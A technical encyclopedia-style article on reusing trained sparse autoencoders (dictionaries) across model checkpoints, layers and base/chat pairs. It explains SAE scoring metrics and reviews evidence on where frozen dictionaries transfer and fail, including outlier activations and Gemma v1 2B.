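# Reusing trained sparse autoencoders across checkpoints, layers and fine-tuned models

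## What a sparse autoencoder is and what reusing one means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal state of a larger network from a few parts out of a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs mostly on language models. They hope each part will match something a person can name, such as Korean text or a legal clause. Each dictionary is trained for one place in one model. Large models have dozens of layers and their developers keep releasing new versions, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse existing dictionaries in other places.

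### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers around one shared channel, the residual stream. The stream holds a vector for each token, which begins as the token's embedding, the model's initial representation of that token. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately, read from this vector and add their results to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later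 layer removes it.

There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of a residual stream vector to be interpretable. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is more reason to expect the neurons inside an MLP layer to be interpretable, but they are hard to read too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features (concepts of its own) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works only because features are sparse, meaning that most are off at any moment, so the few that are on seldom interfere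 with each other.

If that is right, each activation $x$ should be close to a weighted sum of a few directions, one per feature. An SAE is a way to find those directions without specifying in advance what they represent.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

For activations of width $n$, the SAE has a much larger number $M$ of units. Its encoder turns the activation into $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a vector of width $n$:

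$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call each unit a latent, to distinguish it from the features that the model is supposed to represent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), which detects something in the activation, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), which writes it back into the reconstruction. A given latent may not match a feature.

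Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, usually with a penalty $S$ on dense solutions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

Dictionaries differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. This penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks the useful ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent its own threshold $\theta$ in *Jumping Ahead*. Their JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, and their penalty counts the active latents.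 A count gives no gradient for training the threshold, so they estimated one from values close to the threshold.

The choice of activation function matters for reuse because it affects whether the number of active latents can reveal a mismatch. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, this number can vary, and a sudden change is a sign that the dictionary is receiving activations unlike those it was trained on. A TopK dictionary always activates $k$ latents, so the count can't reveal this.

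An invented case with three coordinates and four latents shows the arithmetic. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0, 0.6)$, let the encoder use the same four directions, and let all biases be zero. Say that latent 1 detects French and latent 2 detects legal language. For the activation $x = (4.6, 2.8, 0.5)$ the encoder computes 5, 2, 0.5 and −3.38. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the 5 and the 2, and the decoder gives

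$$5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2\,(0.8, -0.6, 0) = (4.6, 2.8, 0)$$

So the token is strongly French and somewhat legal. This can't be read directly from the coordinates 4.6 and 2.8, because both latents contribute to each. The reconstruction drops the third coordinate, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 gives the same answer. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the best values for the two latents are only 4.5 and 1.5, so the reconstruction shrinks to $(3.9, 2.7, 0)$ and the squared error triples to 0.75.

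### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, two in the example. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For example, if the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 25 and the average squared reconstruction error is 0.25, FVU is 0.01 and explained variance is 99 percent.

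FVU is an average weighted by variance, and one very long direction can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. Write $w_1$ for that direction's share. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{rest}$$

and since an SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, the total is roughly $(1 - w_1)$ times the error on everything else. Their dictionaries for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance and still missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. That is an extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, a widely available set of dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found the error outside that direction to be about 2.1 times the overall figure.

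Splice loss measures the effect on the model's behaviour. To compute it, we replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much the next-token loss rises. (The next-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.) Splice loss does not always track FVU. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable between dictionaries for the residual stream and dictionaries for the outputs of single attention or MLP layers, but splice loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through the stream, so even small errors there harm the model's predictions.

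Many papers turn splice loss into a percentage, loss recovered, by comparing it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{splice}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a case with a clean loss of 1.70, a spliced loss of 1.80 and a loss of 10.37 after zeroing, which gives 8.57 / 8.67, or 98.85 percent of the loss recovered. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed and leaves the model barely able to predict anything, so even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high percentage. A spliced loss of 2.13 would still count as 95 percent here. The spliced loss itself is therefore the better figure to compare. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents, for example, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss in GPT-4,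 but with the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

### Why one dictionary per layer is expensive

The usual practice is to train a separate dictionary for every layer. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, work out the size of one for Llama-3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. With an expansion factor of 32, meaning 32 latents per coordinate, the dictionary has 131,072 latents. The encoder and the decoder each hold a matrix of 4,096 × 131,072 weights, so the total is

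$$4096^2 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion parameters}$$

before biases. The model has 32 layers. Dictionaries of this size for all of them would come to about 34 billion parameters, over four times as many as the model they describe. Then someone has to label the latents, and Ghilardi and colleagues note that even automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars.

The main Gemma Scope release, for the Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven models at two settings each, for a total of 544 dictionaries.

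Training sparse autoencoders for each new version of a model multiplies the work. A base model is a language model after pretraining on general text, and a chat model is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. People mostly use the chat versions, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, again with dictionaries at every layer.

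### Three forms of reuse

Frozen reuse means applying a trained dictionary to a different model, layer or checkpoint without changing the dictionary's weights. Every latent keeps its label, whether or not the label is correct in the new setting.

Warm-starting a dictionary means training it from the weights of an existing one instead of from random weights. The training may be a brief fine-tuning or a long run. At least one large project already uses warm starts routinely. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, and started those for the chat models from the corresponding base-model dictionaries.

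A single dictionary can also be shared between layers from the start. Ghilardi and colleagues group layers whose activations point in similar directions and train one dictionary per group, drawing each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. A crosscoder, a related method, is trained jointly on the activations of two or more layers or models. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model, so one latent can represent a concept even if its direction differs between them.

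Reusing a dictionary would not work between two arbitrary models. A dictionary is a list of directions, and because the residual stream can be rotated freely, nothing makes two independently trained models use the same directions for the same concepts. But a chat model starts from its base model's weights, so it inherits the base model's directions, at least to begin with. Kissane and colleagues tested frozen dictionaries from each of the two models on the other. Layers of one model read and write the same stream, so *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) could start a dictionary from the one for the layer before or after. Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, each develop from the one before, and *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) starts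 each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. For related models of different sizes, the directions have to be translated. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits an affine map (a matrix and an offset) between the two residual streams and uses it to convert the dictionary's weights.

Pruning also changes a model, by setting a share of its weights to zero to reduce the compute it needs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of frozen Gemma Scope dictionaries on pruned models. On the intact Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary had an FVU of 0.011 and an L0 of 11.4. After the smallest half of the weights was removed, FVU rose to 0.077, or 92 percent of variance explained, but L0 fell to 4.5, so fewer than half as many latents were active on a typical token. Wanda, a pruning method that considers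 both the size of each weight and the activations it multiplies, removed just as many weights but left FVU at 0.024 and L0 at 11.0. Explained variance alone would understate the difference between the two pruned models.

Reuse therefore raises two questions: how much training it saves for a dictionary of a given quality, and what the reused dictionary misses or misrepresents while its scores stay good. Average scores are of limited help with the second question. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a concept that appears on one token in ten thousand, and the old dictionary has no latent for it. Even if the dictionary did no better on those tokens than predicting the mean, FVU would rise by at most 0.0001.

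## Applying a base model's dictionary unchanged to the chat model

Frozen reuse requires no training, so if it works well enough, the other methods are unnecessary. In July 2024, Kissane and colleagues published an interim test of it on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained a dictionary for each version on the residual stream at a middle layer (16 in Mistral, 13 in Qwen, 9 in Gemma). Then they swapped the dictionaries within each pair and measured how well each one rebuilt the other model's activations. The swap largely worked on Mistral and Qwen but failed on Gemma.

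All six dictionaries were trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The Mistral dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and were trained on 800 million tokens. Before scoring, Kissane and colleagues removed activations whose norms were far larger than the rest. These were under 1 percent of the total, but the swapped dictionaries could not reconstruct them. The results below for the Mistral and Qwen chat models apply only to the remaining activations.

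| Chat model and text | Dictionary | L0 | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, general text | base | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B, general text | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B, its own replies | base | 190 | 0.33 | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B, its own replies | chat | 168 | 0.30 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, general text | base | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, general text | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
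| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, its own replies | base | 30 | 0.69 | 57.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, its own replies | chat | 43 | 0.58 | 66.6% |

### Good loss, worse variance

Judged by loss on general text, the base dictionary transfers almost perfectly to Mistral's chat model. Loss is 0.02 higher than with the chat model's own dictionary, so the model gives the correct next token about 2 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The transfer looks worse when judged by explained variance. The base dictionary leaves 39.1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8 percent for the chat dictionary, which is a 27 percent larger error. The base dictionary also activates a quarter more latents per token. Since dictionaries generally reconstruct better with more active latents, the gap would probably be wider at equal L0.

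In Qwen, the base dictionary has the lower splice loss, 0.24 against 0.43, but its squared error is about 74 percent larger. Choosing between the two dictionaries by loss alone would therefore select the one that reconstructs the activations much less accurately.

This can happen because later layers do not use every part of an activation equally. An error in a direction that matters little for predicting the next token raises FVU but barely changes the loss. The result also depends on the text used for evaluation. If chat training gave the model a direction for declining requests, a dictionary could fail to reconstruct that direction and still keep the loss low on general text, which contains no requests to decline.

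*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence that splice loss is a lenient test. It compares ordinary dictionaries with baselines in which some of the weights stay frozen at random values. The baselines matched the fully trained dictionaries on cross-entropy loss but explained less variance. In one comparison, the trained dictionary explained 80.5 percent of the variance, while dictionaries with frozen decoders explained 27 or 43 percent, depending on how the random directions were drawn. Two dictionaries with equal splice loss may therefore have learned different features.

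Kissane and colleagues also applied the chat models' dictionaries to the base models. On Mistral, this worked less well than the base-to-chat transfer. The chat dictionary explained 52.6 percent of the base model's variance with a splice loss of 0.28, compared with 68.1 percent and 0.12 for the base model's own dictionary. On Qwen, the chat dictionary came within 5 points of the base dictionary's explained variance, but it needed twice as many latents per token. Two successful pairs, with one layer tested in each, are too few to show which direction is generally easier.

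### Replies instead of general text

People who study a chat model usually care about its conversations, so Kissane and colleagues tested the dictionaries on the chat models' replies to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a fine-tuning dataset of instructions and answers. On Mistral's replies, the base dictionary explained 49.7 percent of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 54.4 percent.

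The gap between the dictionaries is 4.7 points on replies, down from 8.3 on general text, mostly because the chat dictionary got worse. It lost 14.8 points in moving from the Pile to replies, while the base dictionary lost 11.2. Both had trained only on the Pile, so replies were unfamiliar to them. Splicing in either dictionary also roughly triples Mistral's loss on the replies. The original loss is very low, at 0.16, because Mistral always chose its most likely token when it wrote them.

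Loss on the user's side of the conversation is harder to interpret. With the base dictionary spliced in, Qwen's chat model had a loss on the instructions 0.51 lower than the unmodified model's. Lieberum and colleagues also found some cases of this in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute it to chat training, which rewards good replies rather than predicting what users type. Changing the activations can then undo some of the damage chat training did to the model's ability to predict user text, so a lower loss on user prompts doesn't show that a dictionary is better.

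### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B as part of Gemma Scope. To get chat dictionaries for the comparison, they trained on the chat model's activations over ordinary pretraining documents, each placed between the marker that opens a user's message and the marker that opens a reply. For the test, the chat model wrote 1,024 replies to prompts from the fine-tuning data of another Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

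The result resembled the one for Mistral. Splicing in base dictionaries raised the loss on replies almost as little as splicing in chat dictionaries did, and the gap in FVU was wider. To test whether a simple difference in scale was to blame, the researchers rescaled the chat activations to the average length of the base activations. Fewer latents fired, but the trade-off between L0 and FVU got very slightly worse, so rescaling did not fix the problem.

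*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar suite of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested transfer at all 32 layers, with a narrow and a wide dictionary for each, by running about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats between people and a chatbot, through the instruction-tuned model. At every layer but the last, they saw no significant rise in splice loss or in L0. The dictionaries were trained with TopK, but L0 could still vary in this test because a threshold replaced the fixed number of latents after training.

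At layer 15, one of the wide dictionaries, trained only on the base model, raised that model's loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090, at the same L0. He and colleagues caution that the smaller rise need not mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, because the chat task may be more robust to the errors a dictionary introduces. Splice losses measured on different models and kinds of text are not on the same scale.

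The most useful test compares two dictionaries on the same model and the same text, as the Mistral swap did. He and colleagues trained no chat dictionaries, so their test cannot show how much better one would have done. They also scored the transfer by loss and L0, whereas in Mistral and Gemma most of the difference appeared in the variance. Their main contribution is testing 31 consecutive layers. They found no sharp breakdown across them, which makes it unlikely that the earlier results depended on a lucky choice of layer.

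### Separating the change of text from the change of model

When a base dictionary does worse on a chat model's conversations, the cause could be the different model, the different text, or both. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes using six pairs of base and chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. It examined three layers in each pair, about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the way through the model.

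Their base dictionaries had 65,536 latents, kept the 100 most active ones per token, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of general text. Because the number of active latents is fixed, all comparisons are at equal L0, unlike those in the Mistral test. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with chatbots.

Each base dictionary's FVU was measured on the base model with general text, on the base model with conversations, and on the chat model with the same conversations. On average, switching from general text to conversations raised FVU by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3 percent, for a total of 7 to 8 percent.

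Galichin and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points of FVU or relative increases. If a dictionary starts with an FVU of 0.20, a total increase of 8 points would raise it to 0.28, which is 40 percent more error, while a relative increase of 8 percent would raise it to only about 0.216. The total of 8 fits both readings, because points add up to 8 (5 + 3) and relative increases of this size combine to nearly the same total (1.05 × 1.03 ≈ 1.08).

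The figures are more likely percentage points than relative increases. The FVU values in the paper's charts are below 0.35, so a relative increase of 5 percent would be less than 0.02. The paper singles out the two Qwen2.5 models because their FVU hardly rises at all, and that contrast would be hard to see if FVU rose by less than 0.02 in the other models. The Mistral results also fit better with points. Applying the base dictionary to the chat model instead of the base model, on the same text, raised FVU from 31.9 to 39.1 percent, which is 7.2 points, or 23 percent in relative terms. A rise of 2 to 3 points in newer models is plausible by comparison, while a relative rise of 2 to 3 percent would be about a tenth of the Mistral increase. If the figures are points, transfer raises FVU considerably more than "7 to 8 percent" suggests.

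Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models themselves, using conversations. The base dictionaries did about 9 percent worse than these, and they did worse in every setting, despite having more training. They were trained on 2 billion tokens and the chat dictionaries on only 0.5 billion, which the researchers attributed to limited compute. With equal training the gap would probably have been larger, so 9 percent probably underestimates the loss from reusing a base dictionary unchanged.

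Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 is the exception because its base models had already seen a lot of conversation in pretraining, so neither chat text nor the chat model differed much from what their dictionaries were trained on. They did not test this explanation. It could apply only to the newer Qwen models, since the base dictionary for Qwen 1.5 0.5B fell 17 points short of the chat dictionary on general text.

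If the text accounts for most of the damage, training a new dictionary on the chat model solves only the smaller problem unless the training text changes too. The chat dictionaries for Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were all trained on pretraining documents. So were the Qwen3 chat dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, whose training and test text both came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The chat dictionaries in the earlier swaps were therefore not the best obtainable for conversations, and a base dictionary that nearly matches one of them may still be much worse than one trained on real chats.

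### A diffusion language model

The models so far all generate text from left to right, one token at a time. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frozen reuse also works in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a text in which many or all tokens are masked and fills them in over a series of steps, using the whole text at each step.

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with the same settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model, at six layers from layer 1 to layer 27. The dictionaries in this test learned from activations at masked positions, where the model predicts the missing token. They then spliced both kinds of dictionary into the instruction-tuned model at a range of sparsity levels. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base dictionary and the instruction-tuned model's own dictionary gave nearly identical results.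 At layer 27, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the model's own dictionary did. The gap grew when the instruction-tuned model generated replies, each 30 tokens long and produced in 30 steps.

Two details make the close match at the other layers less impressive than it looks. In Dream's early layers, splicing in a very sparse dictionary can lower the model's loss, an effect that is weak or absent in comparable left-to-right models. Loss is then a poor guide to whether the dictionary has preserved what was in the activation. Explained variance matched too, but Wang and colleagues define it differently from most of the work above. They divide the squared error by the average squared length of the activations and not by their variance:

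$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

The denominator includes the squared length of the mean activation $\bar{x}$, which a dictionary can reproduce with its decoder bias alone. If the mean accounts for half of the total, an FVU of 0.20 becomes an unexplained share of 0.10, and any gap between two dictionaries is also halved. The dictionaries were also fairly coarse, with about 16,000 latents and 150 million training tokens each. Finer ones might have differed more.

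The failure at the deepest layer is harder to dismiss, because Llama Scope reports the same exception. In both models, transfer worked through most of the layers and failed just before the output. Wang and colleagues think the base model's deepest layer lacks directions needed for following instructions. This is plausible, because the last layer determines the next token and chat training acts directly on that choice. Llama Scope does not investigate the exception. The tests on Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and the six pairs could not have found it, because none of them went deeper than about three quarters of the way through a model.

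### Base dictionaries in post-training

Some developers already rely on a base model's dictionaries after the model has changed. For example, the Qwen researchers used base-model dictionaries from *Qwen-Scope* during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

One experiment tried to reduce unwanted language switches, such as Chinese words in an English answer. The researchers found latents that respond to one language and added a penalty to fine-tuning whenever these latents became too active on text in other languages. The latents' directions stayed fixed while fine-tuning changed the model they were supposed to describe. In Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger of two training sets, the penalty reduced the share of answers with unexpected Chinese to 0.22 percent, from 0.81 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B the reduction was smaller, from 0.96 to 0.66 percent.

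Another experiment used reinforcement learning to make already fine-tuned models less likely to get stuck repeating themselves. For one answer in each group, the researchers added the direction of a repetition latent to the residual stream. This pushed the model into repeating itself, and the training then penalised that answer. Repetition declined faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested.

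These results suggest that certain directions from the base model still affect behaviour after fine-tuning. Unlike reconstruction scores, they measure changes in what the model wrote, which occurred in each case. But each experiment used only a few latents, chosen because they worked. Steering with one decoder direction can work even if the rest of the dictionary fits the chat model poorly, and it doesn't show what the dictionary leaves out.

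*Qwen-Scope* also gives a reason to expect base dictionaries to remain useful, namely that fine-tuning mostly connects concepts the model already has to particular behaviours. For example, a base model would already represent harmful requests, and safety training would teach it to refuse them. The researchers used a Qwen3-8B dictionary to find safety-related latents that an existing training set never activated, and wrote new examples to activate them. Fine-tuning on 4,000 of these and 4,000 existing examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75 percent. Using 4,000 synthetic safety examples that did not target any latents gave 72 percent. This fits the view that the model already had the concepts, although more varied training examples could have helped for other reasons.

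### Two explanations for transfer

Kissane and colleagues took the transfer as a sign that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. If the base and chat models compute nearly the same vector for each token, a dictionary trained on one will work on the other. They inferred this similarity from the transfer and did not measure it separately. The one pair in their study where the swap failed, Gemma v1 2B, provides some independent support, because its base and chat weights are unusually far apart.

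The other explanation is that the activations do move, but along directions the dictionary already contains. Lieberum and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, speculating that fine-tuning reweights the base model's features and adds some new chat features that have little effect on the next token. This would explain their results, since the missing chat features would increase FVU but barely change the loss. Galichin and colleagues put more emphasis on the existing features, which they say become active in different contexts or at different strengths, with few new features needed. They call this change feature drift.

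The small dictionary from the earlier example shows how a reconstruction can stay accurate while an activation changes a lot. Its first latent detects French and its second detects legal language. For the activation (4.6, 2.8, 0.5), these latents have values of 5 and 2, and the squared error is 0.25. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model treats the same token as mildly French and strongly legal, so that the values become 2 and 5. The activation is now

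$$2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5\,(0.8, -0.6, 0) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (5.2, -1.4, 0.5)$$

The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is only 0.69, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The squared error is still 0.25, because the same two latents reconstruct the new activation equally well. If instead only the third coordinate changes, from 0.5 to 1.5, the cosine similarity is 0.98, but TopK with $k = 2$ still drops that coordinate and the squared error rises to 2.25. High cosine similarity between activations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good transfer.

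Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on the same general text and compared their activations for each token. The cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13.0 percent of tokens in the early layers, 17.1 percent in the middle layers and 12.7 percent in the late layers (medians across the six model pairs). On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was, and the two models mostly activated different latents, so small changes in activations cannot explain why the dictionary transfers on these tokens.

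For the other 83 to 87 percent of tokens the first explanation could still be right, and these tokens dominate any average score. But 0.9 is a generous threshold. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, and the squared distance between them is 20 percent of their squared length:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - 0.9)\,\lVert x \rVert^2 = 0.2\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

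An activation could therefore count as similar even if it had moved about as far as a typical dictionary's total reconstruction error. The evidence is most consistent with many activations changing little and a substantial minority being new combinations of old directions.

The two explanations have different implications for reusing the dictionary's labels. If the activations barely change, each latent responds to the same text as before and its label still applies. If the chat model combines the old directions in new ways, a latent can contribute to an accurate reconstruction while responding to text that its label does not describe. Neither FVU nor splice loss can distinguish these cases, because both measure the quality of the whole reconstruction, not which latents contributed to it.

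## Where an unchanged dictionary fails

The swapped dictionaries in the Mistral and Qwen tests scored well partly because Kissane and colleagues had removed the activations that the dictionaries handled worst. On Gemma v1 2B, the swap failed even after this filtering. Chat formatting and pruning can also cause failures, though the evidence on both needs careful reading.

### A few very long activations

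Kissane and colleagues scaled each model's activations so that their average length was 64 in Mistral and 32 in Qwen, the square root of each model's width. They counted any activation longer than 200 in Mistral, or 50 in Qwen, as an outlier. Outliers made up 0.22 percent of tokens in Mistral's chat model and 0.17 percent in Qwen's. In Mistral's chat model, 53 percent of the outliers were the marker that opens every text and 46 percent were newlines. In Qwen's, 29 percent were opening markers and the rest were other tokens among the first ten in the text.

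Including these few tokens changes the base dictionary's scores on general text a great deal:

| Chat model | Outliers | L0 | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | removed | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | included | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | removed | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | included | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |

The chat models' own dictionaries scored almost the same with or without outliers. A dictionary can therefore learn to reconstruct outliers, but this ability does not transfer from the base model to the chat models.

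Long vectors count heavily in any squared error. Suppose a share $p$ of activations are $r$ times as long as the rest, and the dictionary makes the same proportional error on all of them. The long ones then contribute this share of the total:

$$\frac{p\,r^2}{p\,r^2 + (1 - p)}$$

If one activation in 500 is 25 times as long as the others, it accounts for 56 percent of the squared error.

The swapped dictionaries did worse than this because their proportional error on outliers was also larger. On Mistral, including the outliers raised the mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. If 0.22 percent of tokens caused the whole increase, the error vector on each was about 500 times as long as on an ordinary token.

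Judging by the L0 column, this probably happened because a small share of tokens activated thousands of latents each. For 0.22 percent of tokens to raise Mistral's average L0 from 126 to 170, each must have activated about 20,000 latents. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 17,000, or half the dictionary. These dictionaries use a ReLU, which puts no limit on the number of active latents. A latent normally stays inactive on a weak match because its encoder bias is negative, but an activation with a very large norm can push even a weak match above zero. Thousands of unrelated directions then add up to a reconstruction much larger than the activation itself.

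The 32.2 percent figure also makes the base dictionary look better than the usual definition of explained variance would. With outliers included, the base dictionary's mean squared error was 687 times that of the chat dictionary. Under the usual definition, the two FVUs would differ by the same factor, but the reported ones differ by a factor of only 2.2. Kissane and colleagues probably computed explained variance for each token and then averaged. Researchers using different definitions could therefore report very different scores for the same failure.

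The loss rose much less than the squared error, especially on Mistral. The harm from a bad reconstruction depends on how later layers use the outliers. According to Delisle and Tan's summary of the current understanding, early MLP layers write these massive activations, which create attention sinks. An attention head has to spread a total weight of one over the available tokens even when none is relevant, and many heads put the spare weight on a token with a massive activation. If the dictionary distorts that token, heads in later layers may shift their weight elsewhere, which affects predictions throughout the text.

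Models differ in how much they depend on the dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along that direction with the average over all tokens. Loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions left it at 2.59. Replacing the dominant component raised loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 3.00 to 3.19 in Gemma 2 2B.

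A dictionary can fail on outliers even in the model it was trained on. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on GPT-2 after removing all activations more than ten times the median length. On ordinary tokens, these dictionaries did slightly better than standard ones, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.093 against 0.094. On all tokens, their FVU was 3.53, against 0.004 for the standard dictionaries. The model's loss after splicing in their reconstructions was 5.32, against 4.11 with the standard dictionaries.

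The Qwen researchers removed extremely long activations from the training data for the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries but did not publish the cutoff. At layer 7 of the base model Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 1.02 for one of these dictionaries, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Removing the longest 0.8 percent of activations lowered the FVU to 0.24. If such a dictionary scores badly on a chat model, the outliers may be the cause, rather than the chat training.

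Dropping the first token is not always enough. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it above 99 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Filtering by length is safer, provided the researcher also reports how well the dictionary performs on the removed tokens.

### Gemma v1 2B and large weight changes

On Gemma v1 2B, splicing the base dictionary into the chat model raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Setting the activation to zero gave 12.45, about the same as guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The base dictionary activated 219 latents per token, compared with 60 for the chat model's own dictionary, and its squared error was over 100 times as large.

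The opposite swap was worse. The chat dictionary activated 6,928 of its 32,768 latents on a typical base-model token and raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30. A loss that high means the model was putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens, so the reconstruction did more harm than erasing the activation would have.

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weights. Tom Lieberum, the lead author of *Gemma Scope*, had compared the base and chat weights of several models and found that those of Gemma v1 2B were unusually far apart. This explanation is plausible because a dictionary is useful only while the model represents the same concepts along the same directions, and large weight changes can alter the directions the model uses. But the evidence is a correlation with one failed pair, and the total distance between the weights doesn't show whether the changes affect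 the dictionary's directions. Not all Gemma models have this problem, since base dictionaries transferred reasonably well to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

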